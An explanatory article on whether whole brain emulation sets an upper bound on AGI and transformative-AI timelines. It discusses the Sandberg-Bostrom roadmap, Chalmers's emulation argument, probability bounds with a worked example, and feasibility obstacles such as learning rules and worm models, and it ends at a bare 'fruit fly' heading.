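# Brain emulation as an upper bound on AI timelines

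## Brain emulation, AGI and AI timelines

A working software copy of a human brain would have human-level intelligence, so human-level AI can arrive no later than the first such copy. Many forecasters think something simpler would probably arrive sooner, either an abstract model of the brain or AI that does not copy the brain at all. They treat the date of the first copy as an upper bound, and their best guess for human-level AI is earlier.

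Such a copy is usually called a whole brain emulation, and no one has built one yet. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, no one has faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring diagram that biologists have had for nearly forty years.

### Copying a brain in software

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied most of the vocabulary that people still use for the subject. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

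The roadmap divides the work into three steps. First, technicians scan a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought they would most likely do this by preserving the tissue chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each slice under a microscope, which destroys the brain. Software then interprets the scan by lining up the images, tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), sorting the cells by type and estimating the parameters that determine how each part behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, connected to enough of a simulated or robotic body to supply it with signals.

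To emulate a brain, the builders need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might well acquire all of this information without learning how the parts add up to a mind. They thought the builders would still need some understanding of how brains work, to know which data to collect and whether the running model is behaving as a brain should, but this is much less than they would need to explain thought. Emulation also has a well-defined goal, whereas in 2008 they saw no clear measure of how far AI research was from success.

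The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means reproducing the internal causes of a system's behavior as well as the outward behavior that a simulation reproduces. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a program that makes one computer behave like another. The program reproduces the bits in the emulated computer's memory and the way its processor changes them. It leaves out the currents in the circuits, which make no difference as long as the bits are right. A brain emulation would likewise reproduce whatever matters to the brain's processing and leave out the rest.

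Simulation and emulation can also be defined formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which each input I changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and suppose its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. This definition is hard to apply to brains because even three neurons can behave chaotically, in which case two systems that start out almost alike soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. An emulation would then have to behave as the original might have, but would not have to predict exactly what the original would do.

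*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulating and emulating a brain with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Large language models are "brain simulators" in this sense, as Max Schons, who led the project, put it in a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation. They reproduce some human behaviour by means quite unlike a brain's.

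A very capable chatbot is no evidence that brain emulation is close. The bounding argument relies on emulation in particular because a model that works for the same underlying reasons as a brain should stay competent in situations that nobody tested. There is less reason to expect this of a model that only matches known outputs.

### How much detail to copy

It is unclear how closely the software must follow the biology, and this accounts for much of the uncertainty about dates. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 5 onward, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds smaller-scale detail.

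| Level | Name in the roadmap | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in high-level terms, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional regions and the wiring between them that all humans share |
| 3 | Analog network population model | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The individual electrical pulses ("spikes") of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
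| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
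| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

At the top of the table, modellers need little data but must understand in depth what each brain region computes. Near the bottom, the physics is well understood, and the obstacle is the amount of measurement and computing required. The whole approach assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop mattering to behaviour.

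An informal poll at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that coarser models would do. Two others suspected that the first emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9, even if later ones could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers learned what to leave out. Fiala thought that capturing an individual's brain would require at least level 4, and more likely level 6 or below. The group also agreed that the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

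This was a straw poll of invited specialists (the roadmap lists thirteen participants by name). Sandberg (2014) used it as an input to a forecast in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Each run of the model drew the required level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary biological detail as a central unresolved question. Their minimum for calling a model an emulation includes a verified connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections), connections that grow and disappear, and neurons divided into several compartments. That is roughly level 5 or 6 in the roadmap, though they offer it as a definition and do not claim that it would be enough for a faithful copy.

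### How good the copy has to be

Besides its scale for how much detail a model includes, the roadmap has a second scale for what the model produces. The early stages are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. At criterion 3, the model runs and shows basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Criterion 4 is a "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. Criterion 5 is the emulation of a particular person: the model's activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Later criteria concern filling a social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original.

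Criterion 4 is the one that matters for AI timelines. A machine with the whole human range of behaviour and learning would have human-level intelligence even if it did not resemble any particular person. Criterion 5 matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive death as software, but a forecaster can ignore it, along with questions about consciousness and personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom note that their scale does not seem to need any strong metaphysical assumption until it reaches conscious experience.

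Criterion 3, on the other hand, is too weak. A model could show convincing sleep and waking states without being able to do anything useful. The learning requirement in criterion 4 is also more demanding than it may look. Most brain models so far keep their connections fixed, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes before its inability to form memories showed. Such an emulation would be a striking scientific achievement but would not meet criterion 4.

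Writers differ on whether simulating a generic brain counts as whole brain emulation. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reserves the term for a copy of a particular human and places the simulation of a generic brain between that and looser, brain-inspired AI. The roadmap's broader usage suits the bounding argument better, because the argument depends only on what an emulation can do, not on whether it copies a particular person.

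### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

A machine with human-level ability, meaning one that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to make this measurable by setting the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scoring AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A generic emulation might not meet this standard at first. If it began with a normal capacity to learn but no schooling, someone would have to educate it.

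People disagree about when a machine counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his remark to a definition or a test. If Brockman and Huang are right, developers have already built AGI without emulating a brain, and the bound is true but no longer useful for forecasting AGI. It could still help forecast when AI will meet a stricter standard, provided that an emulation of a human brain would meet that standard too.

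Some forecasters prefer to ask about AI's effects. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant this as a looser category than AGI, since a system that greatly sped up science could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

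An emulation could also count as AGI without being transformative at first. One of Karnofsky's more detailed tests for transformative AI requires machines that can do most jobs at about the cost of employing people. According to the Allen Institute article, a human emulation would probably need something like an entire data centre, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that early emulations might run more slowly than living brains if computing power was scarce. A single slow and very expensive emulation would not transform the economy. The argument that brain emulation leads to transformative AI therefore needs an assumption about price and speed that the argument for AGI does not.

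In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a given level of AI arrives. Forecasters often quote only one or two points from it. For example, Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Sandberg produced a whole distribution for emulation by running 100,000 scenarios. Among the scenarios where emulation succeeded, it arrived before 2064 in half, and the middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Because these figures assume that emulation arrives at all, using them as an upper bound on AGI timelines requires adding the chance that it never does.

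### The routes that might come first

Two other kinds of AI compete with emulation in these forecasts. Neuromorphic AI takes principles or structures from the brain without copying any particular brain. Its boundaries are vague. Eth describes it as borrowing certain key features of the brain's architecture, while the Alignment Forum's *Neuromorphic AI* defines it as AI that gets most of its functionality from the brain. Direct AI, which Eth calls "de novo", is AI that people engineer or train without trying to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, and it includes today's large language models. Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the "neural networks" in these models have very little in common with brain tissue.

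AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to believe the first AGI will not be an emulation. It argues that modelling the brain's components would probably yield enough insight to build something simpler first. Sandberg and Bostrom raised a similar possibility in 2008, writing that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small-scale circuits and learning rules, the result might serve as a general learning system well before anyone had copied a whole brain.

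*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* goes further and says that basically everyone who has thought about the question expects AGI to come first. That is too strong. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the 2007 workshop, still held in 2024 that emulated humans would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, according to AISafety.info. His view is still compatible with the upper bound, because if emulations did come first, they would be the first AGI and the two dates would be the same.

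## What it means to call emulation an upper bound

Suppose AGI can arrive by several routes. Call the date of the first human emulation E, where an emulation must have the full human range of behaviour and learning. Call the date of the first neuromorphic AGI N and the date of the first direct AGI D. If a route never succeeds, its date is infinity. AGI arrives as soon as any one route succeeds, so its date T is the earliest of these:

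T = min(E, N, D)

T cannot be later than E, whatever N and D turn out to be. Adding more routes can make T earlier but never later. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace put the idea informally, saying that having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by one of them.

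No one knows E, so forecasters have to work with probabilities. If emulation has arrived by year t, then AGI has arrived by year t as well. AGI may also have arrived by then without emulation. So:

P(T ≤ t) ≥ P(E ≤ t)

An upper bound on AGI's arrival date therefore sets a lower bound on the probability that AGI arrives by a given year. A forecaster who gives emulation a 30% chance of arriving by 2064 must give AGI at least a 30% chance by then, but could give it 95%. Likewise, if emulation reaches even odds in some year, AGI must reach even odds in that year or earlier.

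The inequality compares the chances that emulation and AGI will arrive by a given year, not during it. Someone might give emulation a 10% chance of arriving during the 2070s and AGI only a 1% chance, because they think AGI will very probably arrive before then. The inequality also sets no lower bound on when AGI will arrive, so good evidence that emulation is a century away would make the upper bound less useful but would not be evidence that AGI is equally far away.

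### Three separate claims

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- AGI will come no later than emulation. This is a matter of logic once the definition of emulation includes human-level ability, but it yields a date only if emulation is feasible.
- Something other than emulation will produce AGI first. This is an empirical claim about which technology is harder.
- Forecasters should treat the emulation date as the late edge of their timeline and make their best guess earlier. This is advice about method.

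AGI will come no later than emulation even if nothing beats emulation, as Robin Hanson expects.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described another way this could happen. He worked out when supercomputers would be able to simulate every neuron in a brain, then suggested moving the dates a little earlier. He reasoned that anyone who could simulate single neurons that well would probably also know how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with modules that need less computation. But if researchers can build those modules only after building a whole brain, he noted, the reduction in computation will come too late, because human-level AI will already exist.

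In a comment on Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano leaned towards thinking that growing knowledge of the brain would lead to other kinds of AI before emulation. But he could also imagine imaging and computing becoming good enough to run an emulation while neuroscientists still understood very little. Whether a simpler brain-inspired system comes first therefore depends partly on whether understanding of the brain improves faster than the ability to measure it.

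*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides indirect evidence on whether brain emulation or AGI will come first. It surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to have this capacity in principle, but that machine learning would most likely produce the first system that had it. About 89% thought it unlikely that any such system would arrive before AGI. People who hold all of these views presumably don't expect a human emulation before AGI either. This inference is loose because the questions were about consciousness and the sample probably overrepresented people who already took digital minds seriously.

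Treating emulation as an upper bound makes sense only for someone who thinks another route has a good chance of coming first. Hanson, who expects emulation first, should use his emulation date as his best guess. Someone who expects direct AI sooner should guess an earlier date, but the formula does not specify how much earlier.

Holden Karnofsky has defended this kind of reasoning about Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates when developers will be able to afford to train a brain-sized AI model by brute-force trial and error. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he thought that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI that way. He still found the estimate useful for judging how late transformative AI could arrive without surprising him, and said he would be "at least mildly surprised" if it had not arrived by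 2060.

Cotra reasoned that once a route is affordable, somebody may well succeed by that route or a cheaper one, so an estimate for a single route should be too low. But according to Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she treated her own figures as a rough central estimate because she thought other distortions had pushed many of them up. Someone can therefore accept the minimum formula without treating a particular route's published dates as an upper bound, since errors in those dates could make them too early.

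Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose criticism prompted Karnofsky's reply, objected that a route to AI sets an upper bound on timelines only if it works. He suspected that scaled-up versions of the language models of the time would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went well past GPT-3, but his objection still holds. It applies less to emulation than to Cotra's route, because living brains already produce human intelligence, although this doesn't show that anyone can copy a brain.

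Views at the 2009 Singularity Summit involved much the same trade-off, with emulation having a later date but a better argument than engineered AI. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain and have enough computing power to emulate it by 2029. The AI researchers Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel thought that engineers could build AI sooner without copying a brain, given enough resources. The article called Kurzweil's analysis "in some sense an existence proof" for AI and saw no such proof yet for the engineered route.

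### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the case for feasibility into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
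3. Emulating it will produce AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers thought biology supported the claim that the brain is a machine, since every other organ appears to be one. He argued that people will be able to emulate it because they can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. An emulation would be AI almost by definition, because he counted a model as an emulation only if it reproduced approximate patterns of human behaviour, and he measured intelligence wholly by behaviour. This let him set aside the view of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a system could behave just like a person without having a mind.

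Others deny that a computer could reproduce human thought at all. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replied that AI need not be a computer of any kind, so if the brain uses such processes, an artificial system could use them too. This reply defends his conclusion but is much less useful for forecasting, because published emulation dates assume software running on foreseeable computers, and nobody has estimated when engineers could build a system that uses these quantum processes. Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that something nonphysical might affect the brain's behaviour. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the question entirely settled.

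Chalmers used "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that advanced AI was a bad idea and prevent the research. He did not count everything that could prevent AI as a defeater, since that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, divides defeaters into situational ones, such as catastrophes and limited resources, and motivational ones, such as a loss of interest. His conclusion is about what people will be able to do if there are no defeaters, so anyone using it to forecast what will happen also has to estimate the chance of a defeater.

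The time scale is very loose, since "before long" means within centuries. When one commentator objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells, their connections and their plasticity. He allowed another century for whatever internal structure and overall architecture remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, imply emulation by about 2300, a bound too late to help anyone choose between 2035 and 2060. He was a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might take only decades.

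In 2010 Chalmers also put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but this was a personal judgement that did not follow from the emulation argument. He also did not argue that another route would achieve AI before emulation did, writing that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He left machine learning, artificial evolution and emulation open, and thought only the route of writing an AI program directly was unlikely.

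His argument also stops at human-level intelligence. Chalmers thought it was unclear whether emulation alone would lead any further, because past a certain point, copying brains more accurately does not produce smarter ones. He thought emulations might still help people go beyond the human level, especially if the emulations ran fast or in large groups. Foresight Institute went further and argued that a thousand emulated brains, sped up and able to communicate, would together be a superintelligence, much as the scientific community achieves things that no single scientist could. The emulation argument needs an extra step like these to put an upper bound on the date of superintelligence.

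### What the bound assumes

For emulation to set an upper bound on when AGI arrives, the brain processes that matter to intelligence must be computable. People must also be able to scan a brain in enough detail and turn the scan into a working model. And somebody must keep doing and funding the research until it succeeds.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that brains are computable, 80% confident that the scan and model are achievable if brains are computable, and 83% confident that people will carry the work through if it is achievable. Each figure is fairly high, but the chance that all three conditions hold is only about 60%. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold.

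Transformative AI also requires the emulation to be cheap and fast. In the model behind the dates in the next example, Sandberg treats emulation as possible once a project with a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion can afford the computing power to run one brain in real time. He thought emulations would start to compete economically with people at roughly $1 million each. An emulation that cost $1 billion would be about a thousand times too expensive, and the price of computing would have to halve about ten times before it could compete. The bound for transformative AI could therefore be much later than the bound for AGI.

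The gap could also be zero. If scanning or neuroscience held up progress for long enough, computing might by then be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

### A worked example

Sandberg's dates all assume that emulation arrives eventually, and he thought nobody could estimate the chance that it is feasible at all. If, for illustration, there is a 60% chance that emulation is feasible and that people pursue it to completion, then multiplying each of his probabilities by 0.6 gives a lower bound on the probability of AGI by the same date.

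| Year | Chance of emulation by then, if it ever arrives | Floor on the chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.4% | about 1% |
| 2064 | 50% | 30% |
| 2080 | 75% | 45% |

These floors barely constrain forecasts for the next fifteen years. A 1% floor for 2040 is compatible with any probability of AGI by then from 1% to 100%. The floors matter more for people who expect AGI to take a very long time. A sceptic who gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2080 has to reject either the emulation dates or the 60%.

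Now add a second route, such as direct AI, with a 50% chance of success by 2064. The chance that at least one route succeeds is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both succeed:

P(either) = P(emulation) + P(direct AI) − P(both)

If the two routes are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the chance of AGI by 2064 is 30 + 50 − 15 = 65%. If instead direct AI succeeds by 2064 in every scenario where emulation does, the chance of both is 30%, and the chance of AGI is 50%, the same as without emulation. Emulation adds to the total only in scenarios where direct AI hasn't arrived by then, so it matters less to someone with short timelines. If direct AI had a 90% chance by 2064, an independent 30% chance of emulation would raise the total only to 93%.

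The routes are only partly independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation as independent of advances in machine learning because its bottlenecks are different. The bottlenecks do differ, and a stall in language models would not stop anyone from improving microscopes or tissue chemistry. But machine learning also helps emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), credits PATHFINDER, a machine-learning tool from Google Research, with cutting the human labour of checking neuron tracings by a factor of about 80. Both routes also benefit from cheaper computing, and a catastrophe could stop both. With some positive dependence, the figure in the example lies between 50% and 65%.

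### If emulation never arrives

Emulation sets a minimum probability that AGI will have arrived by a given year, rather than the deadline that "upper bound" usually implies, because there is a 40% chance that emulation never arrives. This minimum rises towards 60% over time. It reaches 50% only once the chance that emulation has arrived, assuming it ever does, reaches 83%, which happens some time after 2080 in Sandberg's model. If emulation's overall chance of success were below 50%, the minimum would never reach 50%. An average emulation date is even less useful as a bound, because the average of a set of dates that includes "never" is not finite.

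People easily omit the condition when they quote such forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports roughly a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 and attributes the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It actually comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, where it is qualified by "if it ever arrives". Assuming a 60% chance that emulation ever arrives, omitting that condition raises the minimum probability of AI by 2064 from 30% to 50%.

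Sandberg's model includes some of the ways emulation could fail. In 20% of its runs, computing power never became sufficient, and when he fitted the model to a different set of historical computing data, the share rose to 51%. Every run assumed that scientists could in principle turn a scan into a working emulation, so the model leaves out the chance that this is impossible. The 60% in the example has to cover all of these possibilities.

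### If AI builds the emulation

Advanced AI could greatly speed up brain emulation, which can make the argument circular. Suppose a forecaster expects direct AI to reach human level in 2035 and then to produce a human emulation by 2040. AGI would still come no later than emulation, but the 2040 date depends on the assumption that AGI arrives in 2035, so it is not independent evidence that AGI will arrive by 2040.

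The upper bound should use the date when brain emulation is expected without help from AGI. Until AGI arrives, it cannot speed up work on emulation, and if it arrives by another route first, its date no longer depends on emulation. The forecast should still include help from less capable AI tools, such as PATHFINDER.

The mistake can also distort estimates that combine the two routes. Suppose that only 10 points of the 30% chance of emulation by 2064 come from unaided work, and the other 20 from scenarios in which direct AI arrives first and then builds the emulation. Combining an independent 10% with the 50% for direct AI gives 55%. Treating the full 30% as independent gives 65%, because it double-counts some scenarios in which direct AI succeeds.

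Sandberg's model avoids the problem because it has no mechanism by which AGI could speed up emulation. Schons's more recent estimate is harder to classify because he did not give separate dates with and without AGI. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he suggested that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, including success with a much smaller brain first, and put the error at 20 to 50 years. He expected AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubted that the gains would multiply across the whole process, because much of the work involves handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry and physics. His date is therefore probably close to an unaided one, but using it as a bound means relying on his judgement that AI would have only a limited effect overall.

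## Whether a brain can be emulated at all

Brain emulation can set an upper bound on when AGI arrives only if people can eventually emulate a human brain. No one has done so yet, so the evidence consists of arguments about how brains work and attempts to model much smaller brains. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions behind their plan for brain emulation, following Nick Szabo's suggestion that designers of an untested technology should identify their untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them.

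### The roadmap's assumptions

The roadmap assumes that brain activity is computable, meaning that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) could carry it out, or at least that any uncomputable activity makes no important difference to behaviour. A clear example of a person doing something that no Turing machine could do would refute this assumption. If emulations kept failing and nobody could find another reason, that would be weaker evidence against it.

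A digital computer can approximate a continuous signal as closely as anyone likes, so the common objection that brains are analog doesn't seem to rule out emulation. If the computer stores the signal as a number with M bits, the rounding error is about one part in 2^M, or one part in 65,000 with 16 bits. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of around a millivolt over background noise of tens of microvolts, so the noise is at least one part in a hundred. A brain could do something no digital computer could only if it used continuous quantities more precisely than this noise seems to allow. Randomness is no great obstacle either, since a program can include a random number generator.

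The assumption that builders do not need to understand the whole brain would be false if a model with every part correct still did not behave like a brain. It would also fail in practice if nobody could work out how a neuron responds to its inputs without already knowing what that neuron contributes to thought.

Scale separation, the assumption that the brain's large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details, is riskier. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following each atom, but they cannot ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because these affect the large ones. One computer can emulate another because engineers designed a clean boundary between bits and circuits. Nobody designed the brain, so it may have no such boundary. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances in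 a brain can have large effects.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no suitable scale existed. They propose looking for one by modeling small neural circuits at several levels of detail and checking which levels reproduce what the circuits compute.

In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan reported the neurobiologist Steven Rose's objection that the brain may process information at levels both above and below the neuron. Processing above the neuron is easier to address, because if groups of neurons do something important by oscillating together, a model with accurate neurons and connections should oscillate too, even if its builders never planned for it. Processing below the neuron is harder, since the builders would have to measure and model the chemistry inside each cell. That would require a more detailed level in the roadmap's table and delay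 the project, but it would make emulation impossible only if the necessary detail was beyond any feasible scan or computer.

The components must also be simple enough to model accurately. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond), and they were still finding more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation would very likely need some still undiscovered ones, but that adding them would be a minor problem. They thought it might also need to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which would increase the storage required at least tenfold.

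A more serious problem would arise if the emulation needed something that scanning destroys, such as the exact pattern of electrical activity at the moment of death. There is good evidence that it wouldn't need that pattern. People have recovered from nearly drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped, so the structure of the brain was apparently enough to restart the activity.

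The roadmap's last computational assumption is that a practical computer can run the model. This could be false if the relevant processes were small enough. For example, some theories hold that microtubules, tiny filaments inside cells, perform quantum computations. If each microtubule stored one quantum bit, a brain would contain about 10¹⁶ quantum bits, and no ordinary computer could emulate it. Models of neurons and synapses need far less computing power.

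Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed that builders could leave out most of the body. The spinal cord is a partial exception, because it learns. An emulated brain attached to a generic spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months of its own time while the two adapted. But the human cord has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so scanning it too would add little work.

### Chaos and quantum effects

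Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejects scale separation. In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, he argued that whole brain emulation seems impossible on a classical computer. Engineers protect each bit in a computer from microscopic randomness, but brains have no such protection. Heninger thinks brains can behave chaotically at any scale, which would leave no middle level at which a modeller can safely ignore molecular behaviour.

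The roadmap's softer standard for emulation, which tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise, is a reply to this objection. A person with slightly different molecular noise would behave slightly differently but be no less intelligent, and the bounding argument requires only that an emulation have human-level ability. Worms also seem to tolerate a lot of variation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between *C. elegans* worms of the same age and sex.

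This reply works for errors that resemble noise, but less well for errors that always go in the same direction, because random fluctuations tend to cancel out over time and a consistent bias does not. A model whose neurons were all very slightly too excitable could drift into a state that no healthy brain enters. Builders would therefore have to show that their errors were unbiased as well as small.

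Heninger's other argument is that quantum effects influence the large-scale behaviour of some living things. He had argued this in a post called "Whole Bird Emulation Requires Quantum Mechanics", using the magnetic sense of birds as his example. But an ordinary computer can easily simulate a small quantum system, and the difficulty grows steeply only as more particles interact. In a later post for AI Impacts, Heninger described the effect in birds as simpler than a system of two particles. He suspected that biologists had found a simple case first because simple cases are the easiest to find.

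More complicated quantum effects might therefore exist in brains, but there is little reason to expect them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that the relevant quantum states in neurons would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that some mechanism may make these states last longer. The 2008 roadmap found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond those of ordinary chemistry, which modellers can usually summarise as reaction rates. Heninger's arguments justify some doubt about emulation but fall well short of showing that it is impossible.

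### The problem of learning rules

A more practical difficulty is that a map of a brain does not show how the brain learns. Take the formula from earlier, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). In most current models, the state x includes things like each neuron's voltage, while the strengths of the connections, w, are fixed numbers inside f. Such a model can react to what happens and can hold information briefly as ongoing activity, but no experience ever changes w. To learn, it needs another rule, such as:

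w(t+1) = w(t) + h(x(t), w(t), m(t))

Here h is the learning rule, and m stands for chemical signals, such as dopamine, that influence how much a synapse changes. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity may be part of h. In this process, a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after.

A high-resolution scan can at best supply the strengths w at one moment, not the rule h, because many different rules could have produced the same final strengths. Researchers also can't let the animal learn something else and then scan it again, because the scan destroys its brain.

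Researchers could also study learning by recording living neurons before and after training, or by scanning several animals that had learned different things. If neurons of the same type follow the same rules, researchers would not have to measure every synapse separately. But little of this work has been done at the scale of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantive datasets on how connections change in larval zebrafish.

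Computing power is not the main obstacle here. The roadmap estimates that short-term changes in a synapse require only one to three extra variables. Slower changes are harder to model because they alter the wiring. Synapses can appear or disappear over hours to days, and neurons' branches can grow and retract over months.

Small mistakes in a learning rule could also accumulate. Suppose a rule wrongly strengthened every synapse by 0.1% an hour. A model with this error could pass every test lasting a few minutes, but after thirty days its synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be, and it could fail as a copy of a brain.

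An emulation that cannot learn would not meet criterion 4, the standard the bounding argument relies on. A copy of an experienced engineer might answer a question about bridges, but it could not learn a new design method or remember the question the next day. A generic emulation with no education would be more limited still, because nobody could teach it anything. Language models also usually keep their weights fixed during use, but they can refer back to a long written record of the conversation, whereas people depend on changes in their synapses to remember what happened a few minutes ago.

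### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, and researchers have been trying for decades. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of its nervous system that they had assembled from parts of several worms. The diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, is among the most complete worm models so far. It represents 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The network controls a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's surroundings affect the network. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag.

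The model's designers could check only five representative neurons against electrical recordings, and inferred the properties of the rest from similar cells. They adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Other settings might have fitted the same recordings, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they got the synapses right. The model reproduces only one kind of behaviour, whereas real worms sleep, search for food and learn which smells to avoid.

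Signals between the worm's neurons often do not travel as the wiring diagram suggests, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. Randi and colleagues found this in 2023 by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measuring how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecule, and as of 2025 no simulation of the worm included them.

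Critics of brain emulation therefore ask how anyone can hope to emulate a larger animal when there is still no convincing digital worm. Max Schons acknowledges this objection in an essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website, and replies that researchers now have reconstructed insect brains and much richer data than they had in 2005. This is a fair explanation of why earlier attempts failed, but it doesn't show that better data will be enough. If researchers collected complete data on a worm and still couldn't emulate it, that would be strong evidence against the roadmap's assumptions.

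### The fruit fly

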